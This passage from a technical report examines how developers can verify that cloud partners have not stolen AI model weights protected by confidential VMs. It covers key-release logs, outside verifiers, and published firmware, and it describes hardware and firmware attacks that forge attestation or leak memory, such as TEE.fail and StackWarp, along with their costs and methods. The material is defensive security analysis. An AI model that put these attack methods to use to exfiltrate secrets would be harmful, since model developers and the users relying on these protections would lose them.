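2. Its verifier signs a token which states that this is an approved confidential VM.
3. Its key store accepts the token and releases the key.
4. Its log shows a normal release, or none at all.

Starting the VM and copying the weights is easy, because the provider already runs the servers and stores the encrypted files.

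The key store checks only the token, so a false token would work without a forged chip signature. To sign one, the provider needs either the verifier's signing key or the power to change the verifier's software. Both are hard for a single employee to get. Microsoft, for example, runs critical parts of Azure Attestation in their own hardware-protected environment. But Microsoft also writes and updates that code, so the protection is much weaker against a decision by the company or an intruder who controls its software releases.

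The provider may not need a false token if it can bypass the key store's policy. A hardware security module prevents people from extracting the wrapping key, but authorised software can still use the key through the module. The provider supplies the software that decides whether a request meets the policy. Separation of duties and hardware controls make misuse difficult for individual staff, and an outside auditor can test these controls. But the developer cannot directly check whether the software enforced the policy on a particular day.

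If the provider already controls the key store, falsifying the log is probably the easiest part, because the provider can omit the entry. This would be harder for an intruder who had taken over only the verifier, since the key store would still log the request.

The company as a whole could therefore carry out all the steps, but they would be considerably harder for one employee or an outside attacker. This is a reason to think theft by this route is unlikely, as is Habryka's estimate of about a 6 percent chance that a provider would even consider an attempt worthwhile. The log is still not good evidence, because if a provider did carry out these steps, the developer would see the same tokens and entries as in a year when nothing happened.

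A company's concern for its reputation protects the customer less when a government legally compels the company to act and forbids it to tell the customer. Whether a government can force a company to sign a false attestation token is uncertain and depends on the country. Ordering the company to unwrap one key it already holds would be a much smaller demand, so the key store is more exposed to legal compulsion than the verifier.

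### Keeping the key outside the cloud

A developer that distrusts the provider should first move the key store out of the provider's control. If the provider can release the key without permission, it can skip an independent verifier's check.

Google's Cloud External Key Manager is a partial solution. The wrapping key stays with an outside company or on the developer's own equipment, and Cloud KMS forwards each request to that outside system. The outside system can refuse requests and keeps its own log, so Google cannot unwrap the data key without leaving an entry in a log it does not control. However, the unwrapped data key comes back through Google's service, so Google could keep a copy from a legitimate request. It could also send an additional request that looks legitimate. The developer still has to trust Google to handle the data key properly and to report correctly which VM asked for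 it.

Running an independent key-release service is stronger because the provider carries the encrypted reply but cannot read it, and the developer keeps the log. For VMs that cannot depend on a connection to such a service, CENSUS describes how a VM can instead seal its key with the virtual TPM, so that only the same VM in the same state can recover it. The developer can then no longer revoke the key, and later restarts leave no release record.

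Moving the key gives the developer a reliable log of its own decisions. Whether they were the right decisions depends on the verifier.

### Checking the hardware reports directly

The developer can run the verifier too. CENSUS did this with public tools for the CPU on Google's H100 machine. Its client read the Intel report, downloaded Intel's certificates, revocation lists and security-version data, checked the signatures and compared the measurements with the expected values. For the GPU, a developer would do the same with NVIDIA's certificates and reference values. On Azure, the developer would check the AMD report and then follow the signatures to the virtual TPM's measurements of the guest.

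After this change, the provider cannot approve an ordinary VM by signing a token. It would need a forged hardware report, a flaw in approved software or a malicious version of its own firmware that the developer had accepted.

Running a verifier takes continuing work. In October 2025 a firmware update changed the format of SEV-SNP reports on Google's machines, and Google warned that customers' own checking software might break. Google also disclosed vulnerabilities in TDX firmware in February and August 2026. After such a disclosure, the developer can raise the minimum firmware version in its policy so that VMs on unpatched hosts get no key, but only Google can install the fix on those hosts.

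The developer still trusts AMD or Intel to protect their signing keys, and trusts NVIDIA to protect its own keys and publish correct reference values. The developer also trusts Google's firmware on Google Cloud or Microsoft's paravisor on Azure. On Azure, the developer depends heavily on the paravisor, because the guest's measurements pass through software that Microsoft wrote.

### Using an outside verifier

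A developer that does not want to maintain a verifier can use another company's. Intel Trust Authority became generally available for Confidential Space in June 2026, and Lugani and Narjala present it as a way to separate verification from the cloud provider. This works well for a TDX machine because the developer already has to trust Intel for the CPU, so replacing Google as the verifier does not add another company to trust.

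Intel Trust Authority adds another service that can fail. CENSUS found a bug in it during testing and reported it to Intel. CENSUS recommends comparing the fields in Intel's token with the original report, because a customer that skips this step relies on the service as well as the hardware.

Intel's service verifies the CPU's report, forwards the GPU's report to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, and puts NVIDIA's result inside its own token (Intel, 2026). The token lists each GPU's unique identity, which is useful for a release record, and one request can cover up to eight GPUs. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no token. A long delay can cause the nonce to expire, so the VM has to start again.

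NVIDIA runs separate services for checking GPU reports, supplying reference values and reporting the status of certificates. Intel can check the reports with a local program instead, but that program still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. Using the local program makes the check less likely to fail during an outage but hardly reduces the developer's dependence on NVIDIA.

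Intel's documentation also allows the GPU to be on a "local or remote" machine, so the developer still depends on the VM's software to tie the GPU to the VM.

This remedy depends on which cloud machine a developer uses. Intel describes its combined check for TDX, a feature of Intel CPUs, but Azure's H100 machine and Google's RTX PRO 6000 machine have AMD CPUs. Google's H100 machine has an Intel CPU with TDX, but it is unclear from Google's announcement whether Intel's token covers the GPU there, because the announcement lists Intel's verifier and H100 support as separate features of Confidential Space. A developer should test this before relying on it.

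### Requiring two verifiers to agree

A developer can require approval from both Google's verifier and Intel's. A simple way to enforce this is to split the data key into two parts that are useless separately. One key service releases its part when it receives Google's token, and another releases its part when it receives Intel's. At least one of the services should be outside Google's control; otherwise Google could release both parts.

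This protects against a mistake or compromise at either verifier, as long as they do not depend on the same source. For the GPU, both may depend on NVIDIA. As an illustration, suppose that each verifier has a 1% chance of a serious compromise in a year, independently of the other. The chance that both are compromised is 0.01%. If both also rely on NVIDIA's reference values, and the chance of a compromise there is 0.5%, the total becomes:

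0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.51%

One verifier with the same dependence would have a risk of about 1.5%. Adding the other verifier cuts the risk by about two-thirds, which is useful but much less than the hundredfold reduction that two fully independent verifiers would give.

The arrangement also makes outages more common. If each service is down for nine hours a year, at different times, VMs cannot get a key for a total of 18 hours. The developer must still trust the chip makers completely, because two honest verifiers will both accept a forged report with a valid signature.

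### Publishing the firmware

For the developer to know what the provider's firmware does, the provider has to publish source code from which others can reproduce the exact program. A better verifier or an outside key store does not supply this information. With the source published, the developer needs to trust Microsoft or Google much less as authors of the firmware, although reviewers can overlook a flaw. The developer still has to trust the chips themselves and the closed firmware in NVIDIA's GPUs as much as before.

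A published binary is less useful without source code, but researchers can still examine it for hidden functions. If the provider also commits to a public list of every version it uses, it cannot easily give one customer a special version.

Apple has combined several of these measures on Google Cloud. Private Cloud Compute, Apple's service for AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop, ran only in Apple's own data centres until 2026. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple extended it to Google machines with Intel CPUs, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's devices accept only software that Apple has approved, and Apple promises to publish all the binaries. Google Cloud says the two companies also built an open-source host system that outsiders can inspect.

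For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent vendors. This is stronger than using two verifiers, because one stolen signing key would not be enough to forge the attestation. One of the vendors may be Google, whose Titan chip establishes that the server started correctly. In that case, neither Google nor Intel could approve a false environment alone. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every Google server in the service, so a genuine chip from outside the service should not be accepted as part of it.

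Apple designed these measures mainly to protect users' requests, but a developer could use them to protect weights. The measures required custom work with Google and NVIDIA, and Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026. A developer renting a standard H100 machine can run its own verifier and key-release service today. It would have to negotiate with the provider to get published host software, a hardware ledger or attestation from several vendors.

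## Attacks that defeat or forge attestation

The evidence described so far depends on chips that sign only true reports and on memory that nobody outside the confidential VM can read. Researchers have broken both protections on AMD and Intel processors, sometimes with software alone and sometimes with cheap circuit boards.

If an attacker forges an attestation report to get the key, the developer's log contains a false entry, because the key went to a machine that does not match the entry's description. If the attacker can read a genuine VM's memory, the entry is true but the weights can leak from the VM. An attacker who gets the key by some other route leaves no entry. The effect of a given attack can vary by chip.

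### TEE.fail

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik LLC disclosed the TEE.fail attack. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket, to record traffic between the CPU and memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) reports a setup built for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating-system kernel, which a partner already has.

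The most serious result concerns Intel. The Intel programs that sign TDX reports run under SGX, an older technology that protects a single program instead of a whole VM. One of these programs holds the key that certifies the machine's reports. The researchers extracted that key from a server that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", meaning it had every available security fix. They could then use any computer to sign any TDX or SGX report they liked.

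A verifier cannot distinguish such a forged report from a real one, because the signatures lead back to Intel's root key as usual. The forger can fill in the approved measurements, the current firmware version and the nonce the key-release service just sent. The service then encrypts the weights' decryption key with a public key the forger chose. It logs a release to an approved confidential VM, but the weights are on an ordinary computer whose owner can read all of its memory.

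The forger cannot freely choose the processor's identity, because the extracted key belongs to one particular processor. If that processor seems to be running two VMs on a server that should have one, the developer has reason to investigate. But a partner could take the real server out of service first, and the log would then show nothing unusual.

The researchers also got past NVIDIA's attestation. They tested dstack, a software kit from Phala Network for running containers in TDX VMs, with two applications: a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's check with a GPU report from a different computer, while the workloads ran without any TEE protection.

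The GPU report in this test was genuine. The researchers did not extract a key from an NVIDIA chip or break the GPU's firewall, so NVIDIA has no leaked key to revoke. Only measured software in the VM ties a GPU report to that VM, and an attacker who forges the CPU report can make it show that this software is running when it is not. A developer that receives eight valid GPU reports and one forged CPU report therefore has no good evidence about where the weights went.

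Accounts of TEE.fail differ on what it extracted from AMD machines. The security blog Unmitigated Risk states in a timeline that the attack extracted attestation keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. The researchers claim less in their own summary, which says that on AMD's Zen 5 processors they extracted a signing key belonging to a program inside a confidential VM. They do not claim to have obtained AMD's attestation key, which is in the separate security processor. The demonstrated result on AMD is therefore that a machine can leak secrets even when its log entry is accurate.

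Ciphertext hiding, a feature of AMD's Zen 5 processors, stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted contents of a VM's memory. AMD added it to counter earlier software attacks. It did not stop TEE.fail, because the interposer used in that attack reads the encrypted data from the memory bus.

### Why memory encryption permits the attack

The researchers did not break the encryption itself. They exploited the fact that it is deterministic. In simplified form, the processor calculates:

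ciphertext = E(key, address, plaintext)

As long as the key stays the same, a given value at a given address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address, an observer sees only two different ciphertexts there. Once the observer knows one of the answers, he can read all the others without learning the encryption key.

This attack works only on data with few possible values. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), describes it as building a dictionary that translates ciphertext into plaintext for such data. Private keys are vulnerable because cryptographic software often processes them a few bits at a time, and each piece has few possible values.

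Weights are harder to read this way because a 16-byte block of memory holds eight 16-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, far too many for a dictionary. But Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by analysing ciphertext. A thief with an interposer would still probably go after the decryption key, which is much smaller than the weights and would let him decrypt an exact copy of the model.

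Intel chose deterministic encryption so that SGX could protect more memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, the earlier version of SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that a microcode update, which changes how an existing processor executes instructions, cannot alter the memory encryption. The researchers therefore expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

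### WireTap, Battering RAM and BadRAM

Server processors also lack a freshness check, so they cannot detect when memory returns an old copy of data instead of the latest one. An attacker who saves an encrypted block and puts it back later can make a program continue with outdated or misplaced data, even without being able to read the block.

BadRAM attacked AMD servers in 2024 with equipment that cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. It made two addresses point to the same memory location, so the attacker could use one to reach a VM's encrypted memory at the other. Processors can check for such duplicates when they start. Battering RAM, which the same researchers disclosed in 2025, creates the duplicates after that check finishes. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a defence would require a fundamental redesign of memory encryption.

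WireTap is closer to TEE.fail, since it also records encrypted traffic and recovers a signing key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that this takes under 45 minutes. The WireTap researchers used a forged report to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain whose nodes share a secret seed, and received the seed. This is very similar to a key release for model weights, because a service checked a report, found it valid and sent a secret to an unprotected machine.

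| Attack | Hardware cost | Systems attacked | Effect on a release log |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | False entry, or true entry from a leaking machine |
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | False entry on AMD; leaking machine on Intel |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | False entry |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | False entry on Intel; leaking machine on AMD |

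WireTap and Battering RAM did not work on Intel's TDX processors because they use DDR5, the newer generation of memory. A developer using TDX could therefore reasonably have dismissed both attacks until TEE.fail appeared a few weeks later. Another attack, DDRop, works against TDX, server SGX and SEV-SNP with an interposer that costs under $200, according to The Hacker News. The attack requires control of the server's software and only brief access to the machine.

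### Forging reports with software alone

A partner's administrator can sometimes attack a server without opening it. *Fabricked*, by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes an attack on SEV-SNP that uses only software on the host to misconfigure the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. The attack succeeded every time and did not require a flaw in the VM's own programs.

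Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers used it in two ways. They forged attestation reports so that an altered image passed as an approved one. They also let a genuine VM pass attestation and then turned on its debugging mode, which allowed the hypervisor to decrypt the VM's memory without the VM detecting it. A release policy that rejects debugging would not have stopped this second attack, because debugging was off when the verifier checked.

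The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 5, and AMD also issued updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) rate the flaw medium severity and state that Google has applied the fix.

Intel and Microsoft jointly examined 29 possible lines of attack on version 1.5 of Intel's TDX and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them undermined the basic protection of confidential VMs by letting an attacker forge attestation data or take over the TDX module completely. In August 2026, Google Cloud disclosed further TDX flaws that could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks or decrypt a VM's memory.

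Unlike TEE.fail, these flaws are in firmware that the manufacturers can fix. Until they do, the flaws are more dangerous than TEE.fail because an attacker can exploit them remotely and on many servers at once.

### True entries from machines that leak

*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to switch on debugging, which Google's engineers found during their 2025 review of TDX 1.5. The flaw, CVE-2025-30513, affected VMs that the host may move to another server. During the move, a malicious host could change the VM's status from "migratable" to "debug" and then read its entire decrypted memory.

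According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers pointed out that the host can do this after the VM has passed attestation, when its memory already contains secrets. For a VM running a model, those secrets would include the weights. Every field in the developer's log entry would still be accurate. A TDX report indicates whether the VM allows migration, so the release policy can exclude VMs that do. The developer loses little by excluding them, since Azure and Google Cloud do not support live migration for confidential GPU VMs.

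Other attacks change what a VM does instead of reading its memory. CacheWarp, disclosed in 2023, was the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against tampering. It made the processor discard recent changes to memory, so that a program continued with old values. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz et al.) presents a successor that alters the stack pointer, which tells a program where its current working data is. Theobald (2026) writes that attackers can, under certain conditions, manipulate data and take control of the VM. StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5.

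An attacker who controls the VM in this way can read the weights and the key without changing any measurement.

AMD rated StackWarp as low severity. Severity ratings are usually lower for flaws that require administrator access to the host, since most attackers lack it. That reasoning doesn't apply when a developer is worried about its partner, because the partner's administrators already have this access.

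In February 2025, Google reported CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode signatures. The check relied on an insecure hash function, so an attacker could load malicious microcode under SEV-SNP. That microcode could change how the processor carried out the instructions of software in the VM, even if the measured software was exactly what the developer approved.

Some leaks expose the customer's data but not the weights. TDXRay, presented in 2026, reconstructed users' prompts word for word from an encrypted TDX VM without decrypting anything. It observed which parts of the processor's cache were used by the tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model. This pattern depends on the text, so the leak is a serious problem for customers, but running the tokenizer reveals very little about the weights.

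### What leaks on the way to the GPU

Before GPU confidential computing existed, researchers reconstructed neural networks by recording traffic on the memory and PCIe connections. Encryption on both connections now makes this much harder. Gu and colleagues identified six data paths between a confidential VM and an H100 and examined what a hostile host could still learn from each.

The clearest leak was in the commands the driver sends to the GPU System Processor. The driver encrypts the contents of each command but leaves the surrounding metadata readable, including sequence numbers and queue positions. The host can use this metadata to follow the GPU's activity. It can also alter some of the metadata, which might cause the GPU to repeat, skip or reorder commands. Gu and colleagues consider this a partial loss of integrity.

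They also found a timing signal in memory transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than small ones, so a host that measured the time could estimate a transfer's size but would learn nothing about its contents. They recorded 4,394 transfers over the life of one VM. Even if every transfer had been 4,096 bytes long, the total would be only about 18 MB, so this path does not carry a large model's weights.

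The other confirmed leaks were of a similar kind:

- The host could see when the GPU logged a memory fault, which happens rarely.
- Parts of a command queue for SEC2, the GPU's security microcontroller, were unprotected. An attacker might try to redirect the queue to malicious commands, although the signatures on commands may prevent this.
- The commands that erase GPU memory had signatures but no encryption, and the signals that report completion were unprotected. An attacker might make the driver believe that an erasure had finished when it had not.

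None of these findings exposes weights. A false completion signal comes closest, but the memory involved would probably still be behind the GPU's firewall.

The only path that Gu and colleagues could not assess is the one that carries the weights. It runs through closed parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, so the evidence that it is safe is only indirect. The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA.

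For now, an attacker is more likely to get in through the CPU than through the GPU. Gu and colleagues note that the confidential VM has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks the VM does not need to attack the GPU.

### Thefts that leave no entry

An attacker who can extract a key from a machine that already has it does not need to forge a report to make the service send it. Chuang and colleagues also demonstrated this on Secret Network. They used the interposer to extract a private key from one genuine node, which gave them the master key shared by the whole network without attacking Intel's signing programs.

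Key release for weights has a similar weakness, because the partner can record the service's encrypted reply to the VM. If an interposer revealed the VM's private key, the partner could decrypt the reply and use the key inside to decrypt the weights on any computer. The log would accurately record the release to the VM but would have no entry for the other computer. Nobody has reported doing this with a model's weights, but the Secret Network result makes it plausible.

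A developer takes a greater risk by running the key-release service in a confidential VM at the partner's site, because the same attack on that VM could reveal every key in the store without the thief sending a request. The thief might also extract the key that signs log entries and use it to forge entries. A hardware security module is safer, and keeping the key store out of the partner's building is safer still.

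These attacks increase the share of thefts that leave no trace, which was the figure that mattered most in the earlier Bayesian example.

### Excluding machines that lack a fix

The minimum firmware version in a release policy is meant to exclude machines that lack a fix. AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, have three updatable layers, each with its own security version number from 0 to 255: the security processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the CPU's microcode.

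These numbers are useful only if flawed firmware cannot lie about them. In older versions of SEV it could. The processor signed all its reports with one permanent key, so an attacker could install an old version, exploit it to extract the key, and then sign a report that claimed the newest version. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how AMD tried to prevent this in SEV-SNP. Each processor contains a secret root seed, which serves as the seed for version 255. The processor calculates the seeds for lower versions one after another:

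seed (*n* − 1) = hash(seed *n*)

Firmware at version 20 receives a seed that the processor has hashed 235 times. An attacker who breaks version 20 can hash this seed again to get the seed for version 19, but cannot reverse the hash to get the seed for version 21. The attacker can therefore forge reports only for version 20 and earlier, and a policy that requires version 21 rejects them.

The scheme fails if someone obtains the root seed. Shen and Qin extracted it from a Milan processor using only software. They first ran their own code on AMD's security processor through a flaw that AMD had mentioned in a 2021 bulletin without technical details. They could then recover the seed because AMD had protected the fuses containing the most sensitive secrets against reading but not adequately against writing. With the seed, they could forge a valid report for any firmware version.

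The attack requires full control of the host and the ability to install old firmware, which a partner can do through the server's remote-management controller. Requiring a minimum firmware version does not stop a forger who can sign for every version, and a firmware update cannot replace a seed built into the chip. The safest policy is therefore to refuse keys to all Milan processors. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it does not justify excluding later generations.

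Even where version checks work, they take effect late, because researchers usually keep a flaw secret until the manufacturer has prepared a fix and cloud providers have had time to install it. Until then, the developer does not know that it should raise the minimum version it accepts.

| Flaw | Manufacturer's early knowledge or fix | Public disclosure | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked (AMD) | Report to AMD in August 2025 | April 2026 | 8 months |
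| StackWarp (AMD) | Patches available in July 2025 | January 2026 | 6 months |
| First part of the Milan attack (AMD) | Report to AMD on 6 January 2026 | 12 May 2026 | 4 months |
| Google's TDX findings (Intel) | Review from April to September 2025 | 10 February 2026 | At least 4 months |

The secrecy is sensible because early publication would help attackers more than developers. But a developer reading its log in December 2025 could not have known that someone with the Fabricked technique could forge the log's entries.

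Hosts can remain vulnerable after disclosure. If the developer raises its minimum on the day of an announcement, every VM on an unpatched host fails its next renewal and the model goes offline there. Most developers would therefore give the partner some weeks to patch. Verifiers can also be too lenient. SGX.Fail, research from 2022 cited by Unmitigated Risk, found that vulnerable machines kept their trusted status for months after disclosure. If a flaw stays secret for eight months and the patch takes another two to install, the flaw could affect ten months of log entries.

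A developer that has kept the original attestation reports can later identify the affected key releases and use new keys for future copies at those sites.

Revoking a processor's certificate helps only after the manufacturer learns that someone has extracted the processor's key. Researchers report the extractions they carry out, but a thief with a working key has a strong reason to hide the theft.

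Requiring a higher version and revoking certificates both do little against TEE.fail. The server already had all the fixes, so a policy had no higher version to require. Revoking the certificate of a server known to have leaked its key does not protect others of the same type from the same attack.

### Are physical attacks the manufacturer's problem?

AMD and Intel do not consider themselves responsible for fixing TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel acknowledges that the attack extends to its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and to Xeon 6, but maintains its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Customers therefore have to trust the cloud provider to protect the building.

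NVIDIA's white papers exclude only "sophisticated" physical attacks. An attack that uses a board assembled with tweezers is not very sophisticated, but it targets the CPU's memory rather than NVIDIA's chip.

The manufacturers have a reasonable case for their position. A processor cannot easily protect memory modules that technicians need to replace, and encryption with freshness checks is hard to extend to a terabyte of memory. Many customers also worry mainly about hackers and other tenants of the same cloud. They already trust the provider to control physical access to its machines, so an attack that requires such access changes little for them.

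In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) agrees that the attacks require physical access but replies that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Companies advertise the technology as protection from the cloud provider, which has physical control of the servers. Schneier is right, at least about the advertising, because a customer who reads that a cloud provider cannot see her data will not usually assume an exception for technicians who open the server.

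How much the exclusion matters to a developer depends on whom it suspects. An intruder who breaks into the partner's network from abroad has no physical access and needs a software flaw, so prompt patching and strict version requirements are a good defence. A dishonest technician has physical access to the server but may not control its host software. TEE.fail requires both, and a large provider can assign them to different people. Repairs are the obvious opportunity for an attack because they give a technician a legitimate reason to open the machine. Cameras and a two-person rule make such an attack harder, but the developer again depends on the partner to enforce these measures.

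If the suspected thief is the partner itself, these obstacles mostly disappear. The company controls the host, owns the building and can assign one person to both tasks. The same is true of a state that can compel the partner's staff to cooperate and forbid them to speak about it. The fall in equipment price from $170,000 to $1,000 matters to hobbyists but not to a government, which could already afford the more expensive equipment. When the suspect is the partner or such a state, a valid attestation report from a current Intel server in the partner's building is weak evidence, because the suspect can forge one. A report from one of AMD's newer servers is somewhat better evidence of which software started, but it still does not show that the weights stayed inside.

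People who want to use TEEs to verify agreements between rival states face the same difficulty, because each side has to assume that the other will open the servers. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, is optimistic about the technology but considers hardware auditing its biggest unsolved problem.

A developer might accept the manufacturers' condition and release keys only to machines in buildings it trusts, but it cannot identify those machines from a standard attestation report. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that the report contains no information about who operates the machine.

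## Linking an attested chip to a physical place

An attestation report does not include the chip's location. On an Intel TDX machine, the certificates that accompany the report include a provisioning ID (PPID), a number unique to the processor. The developer can therefore tell whether two reports came from the same chip, but not whether that chip is in a guarded data centre or a garage, or whether the company that bought it still has it.

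The essay *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* illustrates this with the virtual firmware that Google publishes. Anyone with a TDX server at home can start that firmware and obtain a report that looks exactly like one from Google's cloud. Google's signature proves that Google released the firmware, but not that it is running in Google's cloud.

The chip's location matters because attacks such as TEE.fail require someone to open the server. According to the essay, that attack takes about 15 minutes. Intel advises customers to understand how the machines they trust are physically protected, and suggests that owners show which machines they control.

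A developer that asks where its weights were decrypted usually wants to know which building the chip is in, who owns it and who could have opened the server. No single method establishes all three.

| Method | What the developer checks | Who vouches for the place or owner |
|---|---|---|
| Device allow-list | The chip is on a list made at installation | Whoever compiled the list |
| Proof of Cloud registry | A witness has confirmed which provider controls the chip | Members of an alliance |
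| Provider-signed identity | The provider has registered the chip or certified the VM's virtual TPM | The cloud provider |
| Data-centre attestation | The VM is on the same server as a TPM that the provider certified | The cloud provider |
| Platform ownership endorsement | A signed statement gives the name of the chip's owner | The owner, or a company acting for it |
| Network delay | The reply arrives quickly enough | Whoever runs the measuring station |

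### Device allow-lists

To compile an allow-list, a developer can send an employee to the data centre when the partner installs the servers. The employee should disconnect each server from the network, send it a random challenge, and record the chip identities in the reports it returns. A server that is still connected could forward the challenge to a machine elsewhere, and the employee would record the wrong chips. If the developer accepts a spreadsheet from the partner instead, it relies on the partner to report the chips correctly.

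The list should include the GPUs, because most of the other methods identify only the server's CPU or TPM.

Keeping the list up to date takes more work than compiling it. For example, 500 servers, each with two CPUs and eight GPUs, contain 5,000 chips. If the partner replaces 5% of them a year, the list changes 250 times, or about once every working day. A developer that cannot send someone each time has to take the partner's word for the replacements.

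Even a perfect list shows only where each chip was on the day of the visit, because chips keep the same identities when their server is moved.

### The Proof of Cloud registry

Customers could share the work of inspection. After the TEE.fail disclosure, the blockchain projects Secret, NEAR, Oasis and Nillion announced Proof of Cloud, a joint effort that keeps a registry of inspected machines. Its specification has three levels. At the lowest, human witnesses confirm that a particular provider controls particular hardware. The middle adds cryptographic evidence from TPMs, and the highest adds continuous monitoring. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, only the lowest level was operating when the essay appeared.

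zkVerify (2025), a participant, describes one round of inspections. The witnesses used prepared scripts to avoid mistakes, sent the machines random challenges, checked the TDX reports on the spot and shared hashes of the results so that others could compare them.

This is better evidence than a partner's spreadsheet because the partner does not control all the witnesses. The witnesses are not entirely disinterested, though, since Phala, one of the companies behind the effort, runs a cloud service on the kind of rented servers that the registry is meant to cover. According to the essay, inspecting every CPU in person does not scale, and the public could not yet search the registry. For now, a developer with thousands of chips would have to arrange its own inspections.

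### Identities signed by the cloud provider

Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes a quicker method for Google's TDX machines. A customer takes the PPID from the report's certificates and looks it up in a public registry of Google's hosts. The record gives the host's physical zone (a subdivision of a cloud region) and the time when Google last issued attestation certificates for the host. Flashbots, a company that develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, has added the lookup to its verification tools. The essay's criticism that Google offered no such endorsement is therefore out of date.

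The registry would expose the home server in the earlier example because Google has no record of its processor. A developer could easily add the zone to each release record. But the developer has to trust Google to remove a host from the registry when it leaves the building. The lookup also covers only TDX, so it does not help with Google's AMD-based RTX PRO 6000 machine.

Azure instead signs a certificate for the key of each VM's virtual TPM. A valid certificate shows that Microsoft recognises the TPM as part of Azure, though the TPM runs inside Microsoft's paravisor. Google also certifies its virtual TPMs, which Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes as Google-managed software. These certificates often contain the cloud region and zone.

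### Attesting the data centre as well as the VM

A certificate for a TPM is useful only if the TPM and the confidential VM are on the same server. An attacker could run the approved VM at home and rent a genuine machine in a cloud. When the developer asks for a CPU report and a TPM report, the home server produces the CPU report and forwards the TPM request to the cloud machine. Both reports are genuine and contain the right nonce, so the VM appears to be in the data centre.

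*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes this attack and a protocol to prevent it, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). The basic version of DCEA is for VMs on a host that the provider manages. The VM compares the startup measurements in the virtual TPM with those in the TDX report. Since the provider runs the virtual TPM, this version depends on the provider's honesty.

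The stronger version is for rented physical servers, where someone other than the provider may control the host software. It works as follows:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the virtual TPM's program. It stores the results in a physical TPM that the provider has certified.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the approved measurements. The physical TPM signs a statement that identifies this key.
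3. The confidential VM includes a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its CPU report.
4. The developer checks both reports, the hash, the measurements and the provider's certificate.

To make the rented machine's TPM attest for a VM elsewhere, the attacker would have to change the rented machine's host software. This would change the measurements, and the signing key would stop working. The certificate, not the measurements, identifies the server, because two servers with the same software have the same measurements.

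Rezabek and colleagues prove mathematically that the protocol ties the VM to the certified server if nobody tampers with the hardware and the provider issues certificates correctly. With an Intel key extracted by the TEE.fail method, an attacker could probably forge a CPU report that contains the hash of a genuine cloud TPM's key. The developer can make this harder by also requiring the CPU's identity to match the one the provider has recorded for that TPM.

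The researchers built a prototype on Google's physical TDX servers. The protocol does not currently work with AMD's SEV-SNP, which lacks the registers needed for the comparison, so a developer cannot use it on Azure's H100 machine.

The researchers treat the region and zone in the TPM's certificate as private information, so they suggest that the VM make the comparison internally and release only a yes or no. That suits a company that wants to hide where it operates, but a developer that wants a record of location should insist on receiving the certificate.

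### Platform ownership endorsements

Intel has designed a simpler document, the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), which links a chip to its owner. Intel defines the format, but the owner, or a company acting for it, signs the endorsement. The draft standard *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) allows exactly one claim in each endorsement, the owner's name, preferably as an internet domain. An endorsement has no field for an address, so if a partner has data centres in twelve countries, its endorsement does not show which country the chip is in.

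The verifier matches the endorsement to the attestation report by the platform instance ID (PIID) that appears in both. The developer must also check who signed the endorsement, because anyone could write one that lists a well-known cloud provider as the owner. Under the draft, each developer decides whose signatures to trust.

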